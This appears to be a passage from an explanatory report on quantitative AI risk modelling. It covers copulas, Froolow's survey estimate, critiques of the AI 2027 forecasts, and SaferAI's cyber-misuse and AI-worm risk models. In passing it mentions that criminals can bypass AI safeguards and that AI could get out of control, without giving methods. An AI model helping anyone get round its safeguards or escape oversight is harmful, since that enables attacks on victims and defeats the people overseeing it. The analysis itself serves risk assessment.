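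The correlation also makes smaller flaws matter more. Success rates above 100% now contribute 31% of the mean, up from about 3% in the original model. Putting the range on the odds instead of the success rate, which made little difference before, now reduces the mean to about $2.4 billion. With a million samples, the standard error rises from 2% to 36%. For a result like this, it's better to publish the percentiles and ask what limits the worst case (such as how much money the accounts contain) before quoting any mean.

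### Shared causes and copulas

AI capabilities tend to rise together because developers improve many of them with the same inputs, mainly more computing power and better training methods. A system that gets better at writing software will often get better at planning and persuasion too. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, represent general capability as a single index that rises by a fixed number of points for every tenfold increase in training compute. They admit that treating compute as one number that determines capability looks increasingly doubtful. But a risk model that draws each capability independently understates how closely they are linked, and will rarely produce a year in which everything improves faster than expected.

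Correlation between two quantities depends on whether a surprise about one would change the expert's estimate of the other. A rising trend doesn't create a correlation by itself, since the expert may already have allowed for it in every estimate. A modeler can ask, "If you learned that there were 100,000 attempts, would you change your estimate of the success rate?" The expert might lower it, because easy-to-use tools could attract many incompetent criminals and banks that face more attempts may tighten their checks.

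But modelers often assume independence by default. Jackson and colleagues observe that some cyber risk models in the style of FAIR, a framework for estimating losses from cyberattacks, treat their variables as independent or only weakly correlated. Murray and colleagues find a similar problem in attempts to quantify safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, an attacker gets past both once in 10,000 attempts, but this could rise to once in 100 if both rely on the same AI model and share a blind spot.

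The shared factor in the code works well for lognormal inputs, but it could push a probability above 100%. A copula avoids this. It is a rule for which percentiles of the different inputs occur together, and it leaves each input's own distribution alone. The most common kind, the Gaussian copula, works in three steps:

1. Draw correlated values from normal distributions, one for each input.
2. Convert each value to its percentile.
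3. Use that percentile of the input's own distribution.

For example, if the first draw falls at the 90th percentile, the run uses about 60,000 attempts. If the second falls at the 80th, the run uses the 80th percentile of the success rate, which can have a beta distribution so that it stays below 100%.

The choice of copula matters most in the extremes. Under a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5, when attempts are in their top 5%, the success rate has a 24% chance of being in its own top 5%. At the top 0.1%, the corresponding chance is only about 5%, so the inputs become almost independent in the region where the worst outcomes occur. A t copula, which replaces the normal distributions with heavier-tailed ones, can keep that chance at a quarter or more however extreme the threshold. No data on AI-enabled crime could settle which copula is right, so it makes sense to run the model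 with both.

### The probability of something that happens once

With fraud losses, the median and the mean are both meaningful, and a reader may want either. The probability of a single event is different. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the chance of a certain catastrophe is 0.1%, and thinks there's a 10% chance that it is 50%. The median of this distribution is 0.1%. But the probability of the catastrophe is the mean:

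0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.09%

Among 1,000 situations like this one, 900 would have a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, which gives about one catastrophe. The other 100 would have a 50% chance, which gives 50. The total is about 51, so an insurer who set prices using the median chance of 0.1% would go bankrupt.

This matters for *Dissolving AI Risk* (Froolow, 2022), one of the best-known attempts to add uncertainty to Carlsmith's six-premise model. The essay estimated the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 1.6%. Froolow, a health economist, wrote it for a contest in which the Future Fund, a grantmaker that had put the risk at about 15%, offered prizes for changing its mind about AI.

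Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, asking each for the probability of every step. Multiplying the typical answers gave 18.7%. Froolow then picked one respondent's answer at random, separately for each step, and multiplied the chosen answers. After 5,000 repetitions, slightly more than half of the results were below 3%. One very low answer makes the whole product low, and high answers elsewhere can't make up for it because no probability exceeds 100%.

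The method comes from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The paradox is that the galaxy has so many stars that we might expect to see other civilizations, yet we see none. In the paper's toy example, the chance that a star produces a civilization is the product of nine numbers, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If we use the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine, the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it contains none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If we instead draw each number at random from that range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, so seeing no other civilizations is not very surprising.

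But the 21% is itself the mean chance of an empty galaxy over all the draws. The equivalent for AI would be the mean chance of catastrophe over Froolow's 5,000 results, which is 9.65%. Froolow's 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, which gives the low results much more influence.

A commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation objected with the example of a bet. Suppose you think your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. You get $80 if you win and pay $20 if you lose. Your overall chance is 25%, so the bet earns $5 on average and you should take it. The geometric mean of the odds implies a chance of about 9%, so you would turn it down. The commenter seems right to accept the geometric mean as a way of pooling experts' answers to a single question, but not as a summary of the finished distribution.

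Another commenter noticed that the arithmetic mean didn't require a simulation. When a program draws each step independently, the average of the products approaches the product of the averages. Froolow checked and got 9.74%. Uncertainty about independent steps therefore doesn't change the overall probability, although it changes the distribution a great deal.

The independence is doubtful too. Suppose an optimist gives each of six steps 20%, and a pessimist gives each 90%. Their totals are 0.006% and 53%, which average 27%. If a program mixes their answers at random, the average falls to 2.8%, because most of the mixtures combine some steps from each and describe a view that neither person holds. Froolow called the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" and later reported what happens when each respondent's answers stay together:

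| How to combine the survey answers | Risk |
| --- | --- |
| Multiply the typical answers for each step | 18.7% |
| Mix respondents, take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
| Mix respondents, take the arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
| Keep each respondent's answers together, take the arithmetic mean | 17.3% |

Most of the reduction in risk therefore comes from the two choices that critics questioned. The 1.6% also depended on a few people, and it rose to about 7% when Froolow removed the lowest tenth of the answers to each question. None of this shows that the true risk is 17%, since the respondents were already interested in the subject.

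Froolow answered that the summary figure wasn't the point, and that it matters whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world because they call for different strategies. The FTX Foundation commenter had a good reply to this too. A 10% risk can equally be described as an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a 10% chance of 99.1% and a 90% chance of 0.1%. Which description is useful depends on what we could find out and what we could change, and we can't learn that from a survey of people's opinions.

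### When the argument itself is wrong

So far, the model's structure has been taken as given. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider the chance that it's wrong. A report that puts the probability of a disaster at one in a million really gives the probability *if the report's argument is sound*. The overall probability is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

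Suppose the report estimates the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound contributes 0.99 in a million to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 10 in a million, for a total of about eleven in a million. More than nine-tenths of the risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed, and making the report's calculation more precise would do almost nothing to reduce it.

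The most extreme example is a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster, a figure that *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) attributes to the physicist Michelangelo Mangano. The collider may well be safe, but nobody can be that confident that the argument behind the figure is sound.

Ord and colleagues collected some evidence on how often arguments fail. One study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. About 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. So assuming a 1% chance that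 a new model of AI risk is flawed seems fairly generous.

They divide possible flaws into three kinds. The theory may be wrong, such as an assumption that criminals respond to profit. The model may apply a good theory badly, for instance by leaving out how banks respond. Or the calculation may contain a mistake, like the mismatch between metric and imperial units that destroyed a Mars spacecraft in 1999. The argument is sound only if all three are in order:

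P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate if the theory is) × P(calculation correct)

A flaw in a model can also mean that the risk is lower than reported, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. But if the reported risk is one in a million, almost any other figure is higher. The correction is proportionally much smaller for moderate estimates. For example, someone might accept Carlsmith's original 5% if his six premises are the right way to divide up the problem, but say 15% if they are not. If they see a 20% chance that the premises are the wrong way to divide it up, the combined figure is 7%. The formula therefore matters most when a developer claims that a system is almost certainly safe.

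A second argument can help if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments both support a risk estimate of one in a million, and each has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. The total risk falls from eleven in a million to about 1.1 in a million. Two models that the same team built from the same expert interviews won't reduce the risk this much.

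The risk if the argument is flawed is the hardest number to estimate, because it can't come from the model. Any estimate has to rely on cruder evidence, such as how often comparable technologies have caused disasters.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

AI 2027 is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. It describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027 and becoming far more capable than people. An accompanying simulation estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human. The simulation forecasts a date rather than modelling risk, but it combines judged ranges by Monte Carlo simulation as risk models do, and critics have examined its structure unusually closely.

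The simpler of its two methods uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An 80% time horizon of one hour means that an AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person an hour. The simulation starts with a horizon of 15 minutes, doubling about every 4.5 months, and runs until the horizon reaches a threshold. Of the two main forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic put the threshold at 1.5 months and Eli Lifland put it at 10 years. They gave about 40% probability to constant doubling times and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The simulation then shortens the time taken to reach the threshold to allow for AI speeding up its own development.

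In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, took the superexponential curve apart. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time needed for *all* later doublings is:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

After 45 months, the time horizon is infinite. That is true for any starting point and any threshold. The table shows how much difference this makes, using the median doubling time, 2,000 working hours per year and no allowance for AI speeding up research:

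| Starting horizon | Threshold | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 months | 45 months |

In the last row, today's AI is assumed to be 60 billion times worse, which delays the result by only about 15 months on the superexponential curve. A Reddit user had made the same change in the actual simulation and still got a most likely date in 2026. The conclusion depends mostly on the shape of the curve and very little on what AI could do in 2025.

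The 10% was also fixed, although the curve reaches infinity after 90 months at 5% and after 30 months at 15%. titotal found little stated reason for choosing 10%, or for choosing this curve over others that also grow faster than exponentially. In one test, two such curves with three parameters each fitted METR's 11 data points about equally well, but by 2030 one reached infinity and the other a time horizon of a few months.

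Running the simulation backward also implied that help from AI made AI progress 66% faster in early 2025 than in 2022, which is above Jurkovic's own estimate of 3% to 30%.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication, accepted some of it and revised the model to treat the 10% as uncertain. He still considered it the least bad timelines model available. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, another writer welcomed the critique but thought that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. This objection has some merit, since a forecaster may have good reasons to expect a break from the trend, but it doesn't justify using a curve on which the starting point barely matters.

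The group replaced the model in December 2025 with a much larger one, the AI Futures Model. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counted 33 parameters in it, compared with eight in METR's alternative. It also found that one of the 33, which controls whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially, could move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049, so the new model still had the old problem.

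In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead themselves wrote that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which horizon would be enough or how its growth will change. They added two methods, one that extrapolates AI companies' revenue and another, their favorite, that extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers.

The forecasts have moved in both directions. The first row shows Lifland's own median, which was later than the December 2028 date his model produced. The next three rows show the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, including the change reported in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

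| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Median of 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Median of late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, according to all the authors |

The last row comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They count AI as a "superhuman AI researcher" roughly once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. It changed mainly because a METR investigation of Anthropic found that the company's AI progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase.

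凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives METR's central estimate that scores on an index of tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, it sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which puts reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were. With the same 80% share, AI would have sped up progress by a factor of between 1.1 and 2.5. The evidence clearly points to faster progress, but how much faster depends heavily on the model used to measure it.

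If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, that would show that the forecasters' overall judgment was better than their mathematics. It would not validate the 2025 curve, because many other curves pass through the same date.

### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis changes a model's inputs to see how much the result moves. The simplest version changes one input at a time. Suppose researchers narrow the range for the success rate in the original fraud model from 0.1%–10% to 0.32%–3.2%. The median loss stays at about $10 million, but the mean falls from $189 million to about $91 million. If the same effort would only slightly narrow the range for the number of attempts, they should study the success rate first.

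Changing one input at a time can miss the effects of combinations. Suppose a thief has to defeat two separate safeguards, and each fails 1% of the time. Raising either failure rate to 50% gives the thief a 0.5% chance of success, which looks tolerable, but raising both gives a 25% chance. It's better to vary all the inputs together over many runs, then work out how much of the variation in the result comes from each input and each combination.

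Even a thorough sensitivity analysis covers only what the modeler decided to vary. A sensitivity analysis of the original AI 2027 simulation would not have tested the 10% or the 15 minutes, because both were fixed.

The range of values tested matters too. The second AI 2027 method used a benchmark called RE-Bench, on which the forecasters took 1.5 as the score of the best human expert. They assumed that AI scores would level off at 2.0, tried ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25, and reported that the forecast didn't change much. As titotal noted, it couldn't have changed much, because every ceiling they tried was above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never have reached the expert's score. The fitted curve also wasn't connected to the simulation. The forecasters had entered the date directly, although Lifland said the curve had informed their choice.

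Varying a model's inputs cannot reveal a part that the model lacks. Until 2026, the AI Futures Model left out the time a company needs to retrain its AI after discovering a better method. Its developers found this gap by thinking about how AI companies work, and filling it made very fast progress less likely. Froolow made a similar change in a follow-up essay by letting dangerous AI and a solution to the alignment problem arrive in either order, which cut the estimated risk by about a third. Asking an outsider to build a rival model from scratch probably does more to find such problems than running the original model another thousand times.

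### Averaging over several models

Once there are rival models, the modeler can give each one a weight and average their probabilities. Suppose three models estimate the chance of a catastrophe:

| Model | Weight | Probability | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extrapolation from past incidents | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Step-by-step scenario | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Fast, general rise in AI capabilities | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |
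| Average | | | 2.07% |

The least trusted model supplies nearly three-quarters of the total, so dropping it because it's "only 5% likely" would be a serious mistake. Giving it a weight of 1% instead of 5% would reduce the total to about 0.9%, so most of the debate should be about that weight.

A commenter on Froolow's essay suggested averaging several models rather than relying on Carlsmith's structure alone. Including a model like Soares's, in which survival rather than disaster requires several conditions, should offset some of the bias from multiplying many steps. This only partly solves the problem, because any route to disaster missing from every model is also missing from the average.

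The standard way to set weights, Bayesian model averaging, multiplies each model's initial weight by the probability of the data under that model, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. This works well when the data favor one model. titotal's two curves fitted the data about equally well, so their weights would hardly change, even though their forecasts for 2030 were very different. For most AI risks, the weights will be judgments and should be published as such.

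*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses three methods, which each author weighted separately. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three himself. The authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs. METR's eight-parameter model is a better check because other people built it.

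Forecasters should also reserve some probability for the possibility that every model is wrong. Lifland and Halstead both did this in August 2026. Halstead got a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from the model and lowered it to 60%, partly for "unknown unknowns". Lifland moved his dates later for much the same reason. Three months later, both moved their forecasts earlier in response to METR's findings. Their caution was reasonable, but allowing for unknown errors should usually widen a forecast in both directions, unless there's a specific reason to think the errors all point one way.

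## Published models of AI misuse

Models of AI misuse face all of these difficulties, usually with less data than the timelines forecasters had. The most detailed published examples are SaferAI's nine models of cyberattacks, presented in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Each estimates the expected yearly damage from one kind of attack at three levels of AI capability: no useful AI, the best AI of late 2025, and an AI that can solve every task on two tests of hacking skill.

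The table lists the nine scenarios. Skill runs from level 1 (hobbyists) to level 5 (the most capable states).

| Attackers' skill | Attack | Estimated damage with late-2025 AI, compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Phishing (fraudulent messages) | Higher, with the largest increase of the nine |
| 2 | Data theft and extortion | Higher |
| 2 | Selling stolen access to networks | Higher |
| 3 | Knocking online services offline | Higher |
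| 3 | Ransomware against small companies | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against large companies | Lower |
| 4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Higher |
| 4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Higher |
| 5 | Espionage | Lower |

Four cybersecurity experts helped choose the scenarios. Two pairs of scenarios differ only in the size of the victim, to test whether AI lets attackers move on to larger and better-defended targets. The results for ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) showed little sign of this, since the estimated number of attackers rose for small companies but hardly changed for large ones. The infrastructure results were mixed.

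### How SaferAI built the models

Each model multiplies the four factors from the earlier formula: attackers, attempts, probability of success and damage. To estimate the probability of success, SaferAI divides an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard list of 14 attacker goals. Each step either succeeds or fails, so the models can't represent an attacker who partly succeeds at one step and finds later steps harder.

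The estimates without AI come mostly from records of the previous two or three years, before many criminals used AI. For the estimates with AI, SaferAI needed risk indicators, which are measurable properties of an AI system that experts could relate to each factor. The team looked at more than 20 benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which SaferAI ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so SaferAI had an AI model rank the tasks in four ways and combined the rankings. The best AI systems of late 2025 solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench.

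Experts then estimated each factor for an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. SaferAI used human experts for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. It invited 43 experts, and nine accepted. Each expert had to estimate ten factors for each of five benchmark tasks. They had to give a range and a reason for each of these 50 estimates, then revise them after a discussion, as the IDEA protocol requires. Estimating this scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

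The link between benchmark and factor is weak in places. The largest increase was for phishing, which depends on deceiving people, and neither benchmark tests whether an AI can do that. The result may still be right, since AI is good at writing personalized messages, but it reflects general opinions about AI much more than anything the benchmarks measured.

The human experts became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable. They disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement over quantities grew as the benchmark task got harder. We should expect some of this, because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no obvious limit.

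Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average. An expert who knows that eight colleagues disagree has some reason to be less sure. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38. One expert gave the same estimate for all five tasks of a benchmark. Another's estimate with AI was a third of their estimate without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. With only nine experts, mistakes like these can noticeably change the result.

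SaferAI compares the logarithms of the changes to find which factor contributes most to an increase. In the earlier example of criminals who telephone a bank, AI multiplied the number of groups by 2, the attempts per group by 2.5 and the chance of success by 8. The logarithms of these numbers are 0.69, 0.92 and 2.08, which add up to 3.69, the logarithm of the total 40-fold increase. So 19% of the increase comes from more groups, 25% from more attempts and 56% from more frequent success. The most important factor varied across SaferAI's nine scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

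### Simulated experts

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI got its estimates from an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it instructed to answer as five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human specialist checked all the answers for implausible ones.

In the ransomware scenario, where simulated and human experts can be compared, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These errors compound when the model multiplies the factors. If the figures for attackers, attempts and damage were all 70% lower, the total would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 3% of the human total. In some of SaferAI's results, the human estimate of the increase in risk was more than ten times the simulated one.

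The human estimates may be wrong. Their mean was higher than at least three-quarters of the results simulated from them, so a fairly small number of very high values must account for much of it. But eight of the nine results come from simulated experts, who gave much lower answers than people the only time SaferAI could compare the two. We could still rank the scenarios if the simulated experts underestimated all of them by about the same factor, but nobody has tested that.

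The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, perhaps because all five were the same AI model. They sometimes estimated less risk for an AI that could solve a harder task, even though their instructions said it could solve all the easier ones too. SaferAI suggests they may have reacted to how relevant the task seemed, or that its difficulty ranking was wrong.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. (Fritz also worked on SaferAI's cyber models.) They asked the panels to predict an AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark from other agents' scores. Panels simulated by the two strongest AI models had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the other agents' average. The panels' ranges were much worse than their best guesses, and contained the true score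 only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

Predicting a benchmark score from other scores is also much easier than predicting what criminals will do, so the small errors are weak evidence of accuracy on SaferAI's questions. When Lorenz and Fritz reran the ransomware study, they traced a systematic gap between the human and simulated panels to an ambiguous question, and the estimates became consistent once they had clarified it. Some of the disagreement that SaferAI found may therefore have come from the wording of its questions. Even if nobody trusts simulated experts' estimates, researchers could use them to find unclear questions before spending eight weeks with human experts.

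### When AI appears to reduce the risk

The two scenarios in which AI reduced the expected damage look surprising. The simulated experts wrote that AI tools of late 2025 would mislead highly skilled attackers or slow them down, though they admitted that attackers at the highest level could probably limit such problems. Their explanation isn't very convincing, because an attacker who finds a tool unhelpful can stop using it.

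Murray and colleagues identify a second cause, an artifact of the method. The baseline estimates often had wide, lopsided ranges. The simulated experts saw those ranges but tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ones for the case with AI, which can lower the mean even when the best guess goes up.

In a fictitious example, the baseline damage from one attack is between $0 and $20 million, and most likely $1 million. The mean of a PERT distribution with those values is (0 + 4 × 1 + 20)/6, or $4 million. A simulated expert then estimates that AI makes the attack worse, with a most likely value of $1.5 million and a range from $0.5 million to $4 million. The new mean is (0.5 + 4 × 1.5 + 4)/6, or $1.75 million. The mean damage falls by more than half, although the expert's estimate was that AI increases it.

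The same thing probably happened in some of the seven scenarios where risk went up, in which case their increases are too small. SaferAI could avoid the problem by asking experts how many times larger the damage would be with AI. The model would multiply the baseline distribution by the answer, which would keep the baseline's long upper tail, and the mean could fall only if the expert thought AI would make attackers less effective.

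### What the cyber models leave out

Murray and colleagues list many other limitations. Some of them make the estimates too high:

- *Defenses stay the same.* The models let criminals use better AI but don't let companies respond. SaferAI's reason is that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders.
- *Attackers have unrestricted access.* The models assume that criminals can get around any safeguards on the AI system. A further factor for the chance of getting access would fix this, but SaferAI left it out because determined users could still bypass the safeguards of leading systems.

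Other factors make the totals too low. Experts gave ranges for the average damage from an attack, and SaferAI thinks they had trouble accounting for rare disasters that would raise that average. The upper limit of the PERT distribution has a similar effect. These effects and the low quantities from the simulated experts make it hard to tell whether the totals are too high or too low.

The models treat the factors as independent, except for the links between successive steps of an attack. Each run takes all its inputs from one expert, which only partly makes up for this. SaferAI has so far avoided copulas, which could model the missing dependence, because experts would have to estimate even more parameters.

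The baseline data are poor as well. Criminals don't publish their failures, and many victims hide attacks to protect their reputations. SaferAI hasn't yet compared the models' results with records of real incidents. The nine scenarios also don't add up to the total risk from cyberattacks, because the team often had to narrow a scenario before anyone could estimate its risk.

For these reasons, Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers in decisions. They think the results are better suited to setting priorities and judging the direction of a change. Their view on direction seems a little optimistic, since narrow intervals may have reversed the direction in two of the nine scenarios.

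### The yearly cost of cybercrime

A model of AI uplift needs a baseline, but estimates of the annual global cost of cybercrime range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. One of the highest, $22.5 trillion from a RAND model, would be about 22% of the world's economic output. Another RAND model counted all of a company's assets, which would have included things a hacker couldn't damage, such as a cornfield.

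Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, reviewed 27 such estimates for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research organization. Their own estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It includes online fraud as well as hacking, but leaves out indirect harm such as lost sales and stolen trade secrets. It has three parts:

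- businesses' losses and repair costs, about $200 billion;
- individuals' losses, about $200 billion;
- spending on prevention, about $100 billion.

The business figure starts from a British government survey of 2,180 companies. The table shows how it becomes a global figure.

| Input | Value | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies with a breach or attack in the past year | 43% | |
| Share of those that suffered some harm | 16% | |
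| Average cost of a harmed company's worst incident | £8,260 | $726 per company surveyed |
| Cost of all incidents, relative to the worst one | × 3 | $2,180 per company |
| British companies with employees | 1.4 million | $3.0 billion |
| Adding the public sector | × 1.8 | $5.5 billion |
| From Britain to the world, by economic output | × 32 | $176 billion |

The multiplier of 3 is probably the weakest input. The survey asked companies for the cost of only their worst incident, but those with a breach reported about 20 attacks a year on average. If only the worst incident cost anything, the multiplier would be 1 and the global figure would be $59 billion. If all 20 were equally costly, the multiplier would be 20 and the global figure would be $1.2 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues chose 3 by judgment. They think the true value is closer to the low end because a company's worst incident probably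 accounts for much of its losses.

The average cost of the worst incident is also less reliable than it looks. Fewer than 80 companies with 250 or more employees gave cost data, and a few British companies have over 100,000 employees. If costs rise with company size, the average could depend heavily on whether the sample included one of them.

The figure for individuals comes from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, who lost an average of $49 each to six kinds of crime. To include other kinds, the calculation divides by the share of cybercrime that those six represent. The table in the GovAI report lists this share as 14%, its value for 2024, but the table's formula uses the older figure of 30%. Using 14% instead would raise the result from about $207 billion to about $444 billion, and the total for all cybercrime to roughly $740 billion. This choice matters more than most of the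 other inputs, though there is some reason to prefer 30%, because the two figures weight the crimes differently and the survey's authors used 30%.

To estimate spending on prevention, Lukosiute and colleagues started with three market research firms' estimates of worldwide cybersecurity spending, which ranged from $155 billion to $244 billion. They used $200 billion and assumed that half pays for prevention and half for cleaning up after attacks, a cost the business figure already includes. They couldn't check how the firms had arrived at their estimates.

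The interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion is also a judgment rather than a simulation result. The choice of distribution matters when using it in a model. In Squiggle, `100 to 1000` produces a lognormal distribution with a median of about $316 billion, well below the central estimate of $500 billion.

The estimate is useful to AI companies despite its wide uncertainty. OpenAI's safety framework describes severe harm as damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, AI would need to raise that cost by 20% to add $100 billion. At the bottom of the interval, AI would have to double the cost to add that much, while at the top a 10% increase would be enough. Criminals could plausibly achieve a 20% increase just by using AI to carry out existing attacks more efficiently.

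However, nobody could detect a 20% increase in the available statistics. Errors in the estimate cancel out between years only if they stay constant, and these errors change as people report different crimes, governments change their definitions, and criminals move to new kinds of fraud. The six crimes in the American survey fell from 30% to 14% of the total in about five years, and a change like that could easily hide the effect of AI or be mistaken for it.

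### Computer worms

Total losses from cybercrime come from a very large number of mostly small incidents. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) instead examines single attacks that do enormous damage. A worm is a program that spreads between computers on its own, and the report covers worms that destroy or lock data. The two best known, WannaCry and NotPetya, struck in 2017 and cost roughly $1 billion and $10 billion. Halstead and Righetti think worse versions could have caused about $100 billion of damage each.

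SaferAI's experts had to guess what an AI's puzzle-solving ability would mean for real attacks. The worm report instead starts from a hypothetical experiment in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the rare, powerful kind of exploit that such worms need. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The experts therefore don't have to make the difficult guess of how a benchmark score would affect people's abilities. But somebody has to run the experiment before anyone can apply the estimate to an actual AI system.

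Halstead and Righetti estimated the risk from a worm by multiplying the number of attackers capable of releasing one, their willingness to do so, and the damage it would do. They also asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to estimate the total risk directly. Each wave of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents.

| Method | Estimated effect of the AI capability |
| --- | --- |
| Model, first major worm only | Adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to expected damage |
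| Direct estimate, chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 | Roughly triples |
| Direct estimate, damage from all worms in 2026 | Rises two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars |

The totals differ partly because the model stops at the first major worm. All the figures assume that anyone can download the AI system and that it has no safeguards. The median respondent thought that adding safeguards or giving trusted defenders the system four months early would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

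The willingness of states to release such worms is probably the weakest input, because it depends on the decisions of a few governments. Respondents disagreed strongly about it and about the abilities of mid-level attackers, but their medians for the total risk were similar. SaferAI, by contrast, found that experts agreed more easily on narrow questions. Respondents' different views about the parts may have canceled out. They had also read an interim version of the report before answering, and its figures may have made their totals more alike.

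The respondents were probably wrong about timing. The median expert expected AI to reach the specified level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. In 2026, Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which was far better at writing exploits than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti now call the forecasts conservative. When they wrote the report, they didn't think AI had reached the level, because Anthropic hadn't publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards against hacking. But they found it hard to rule out that such a version would reach it.

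That mistake makes the damage estimates more urgent but doesn't undermine them, because they already assume that AI has reached the level in question. If the report had combined damage and timing into one forecast for 2026, the expected damage would have been close to the figure without AI progress, and readers might have ignored it.

GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page also lists a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on attacks against the US power grid. A catastrophic attack would mean a blackout lasting roughly a week for about 100 million people, about 10,000 times the disruption caused by any recorded cyberattack on a grid. An estimate for that scenario has to extrapolate much further from experience than one for a worm, which has precedents of roughly the right size.

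### Biological risk

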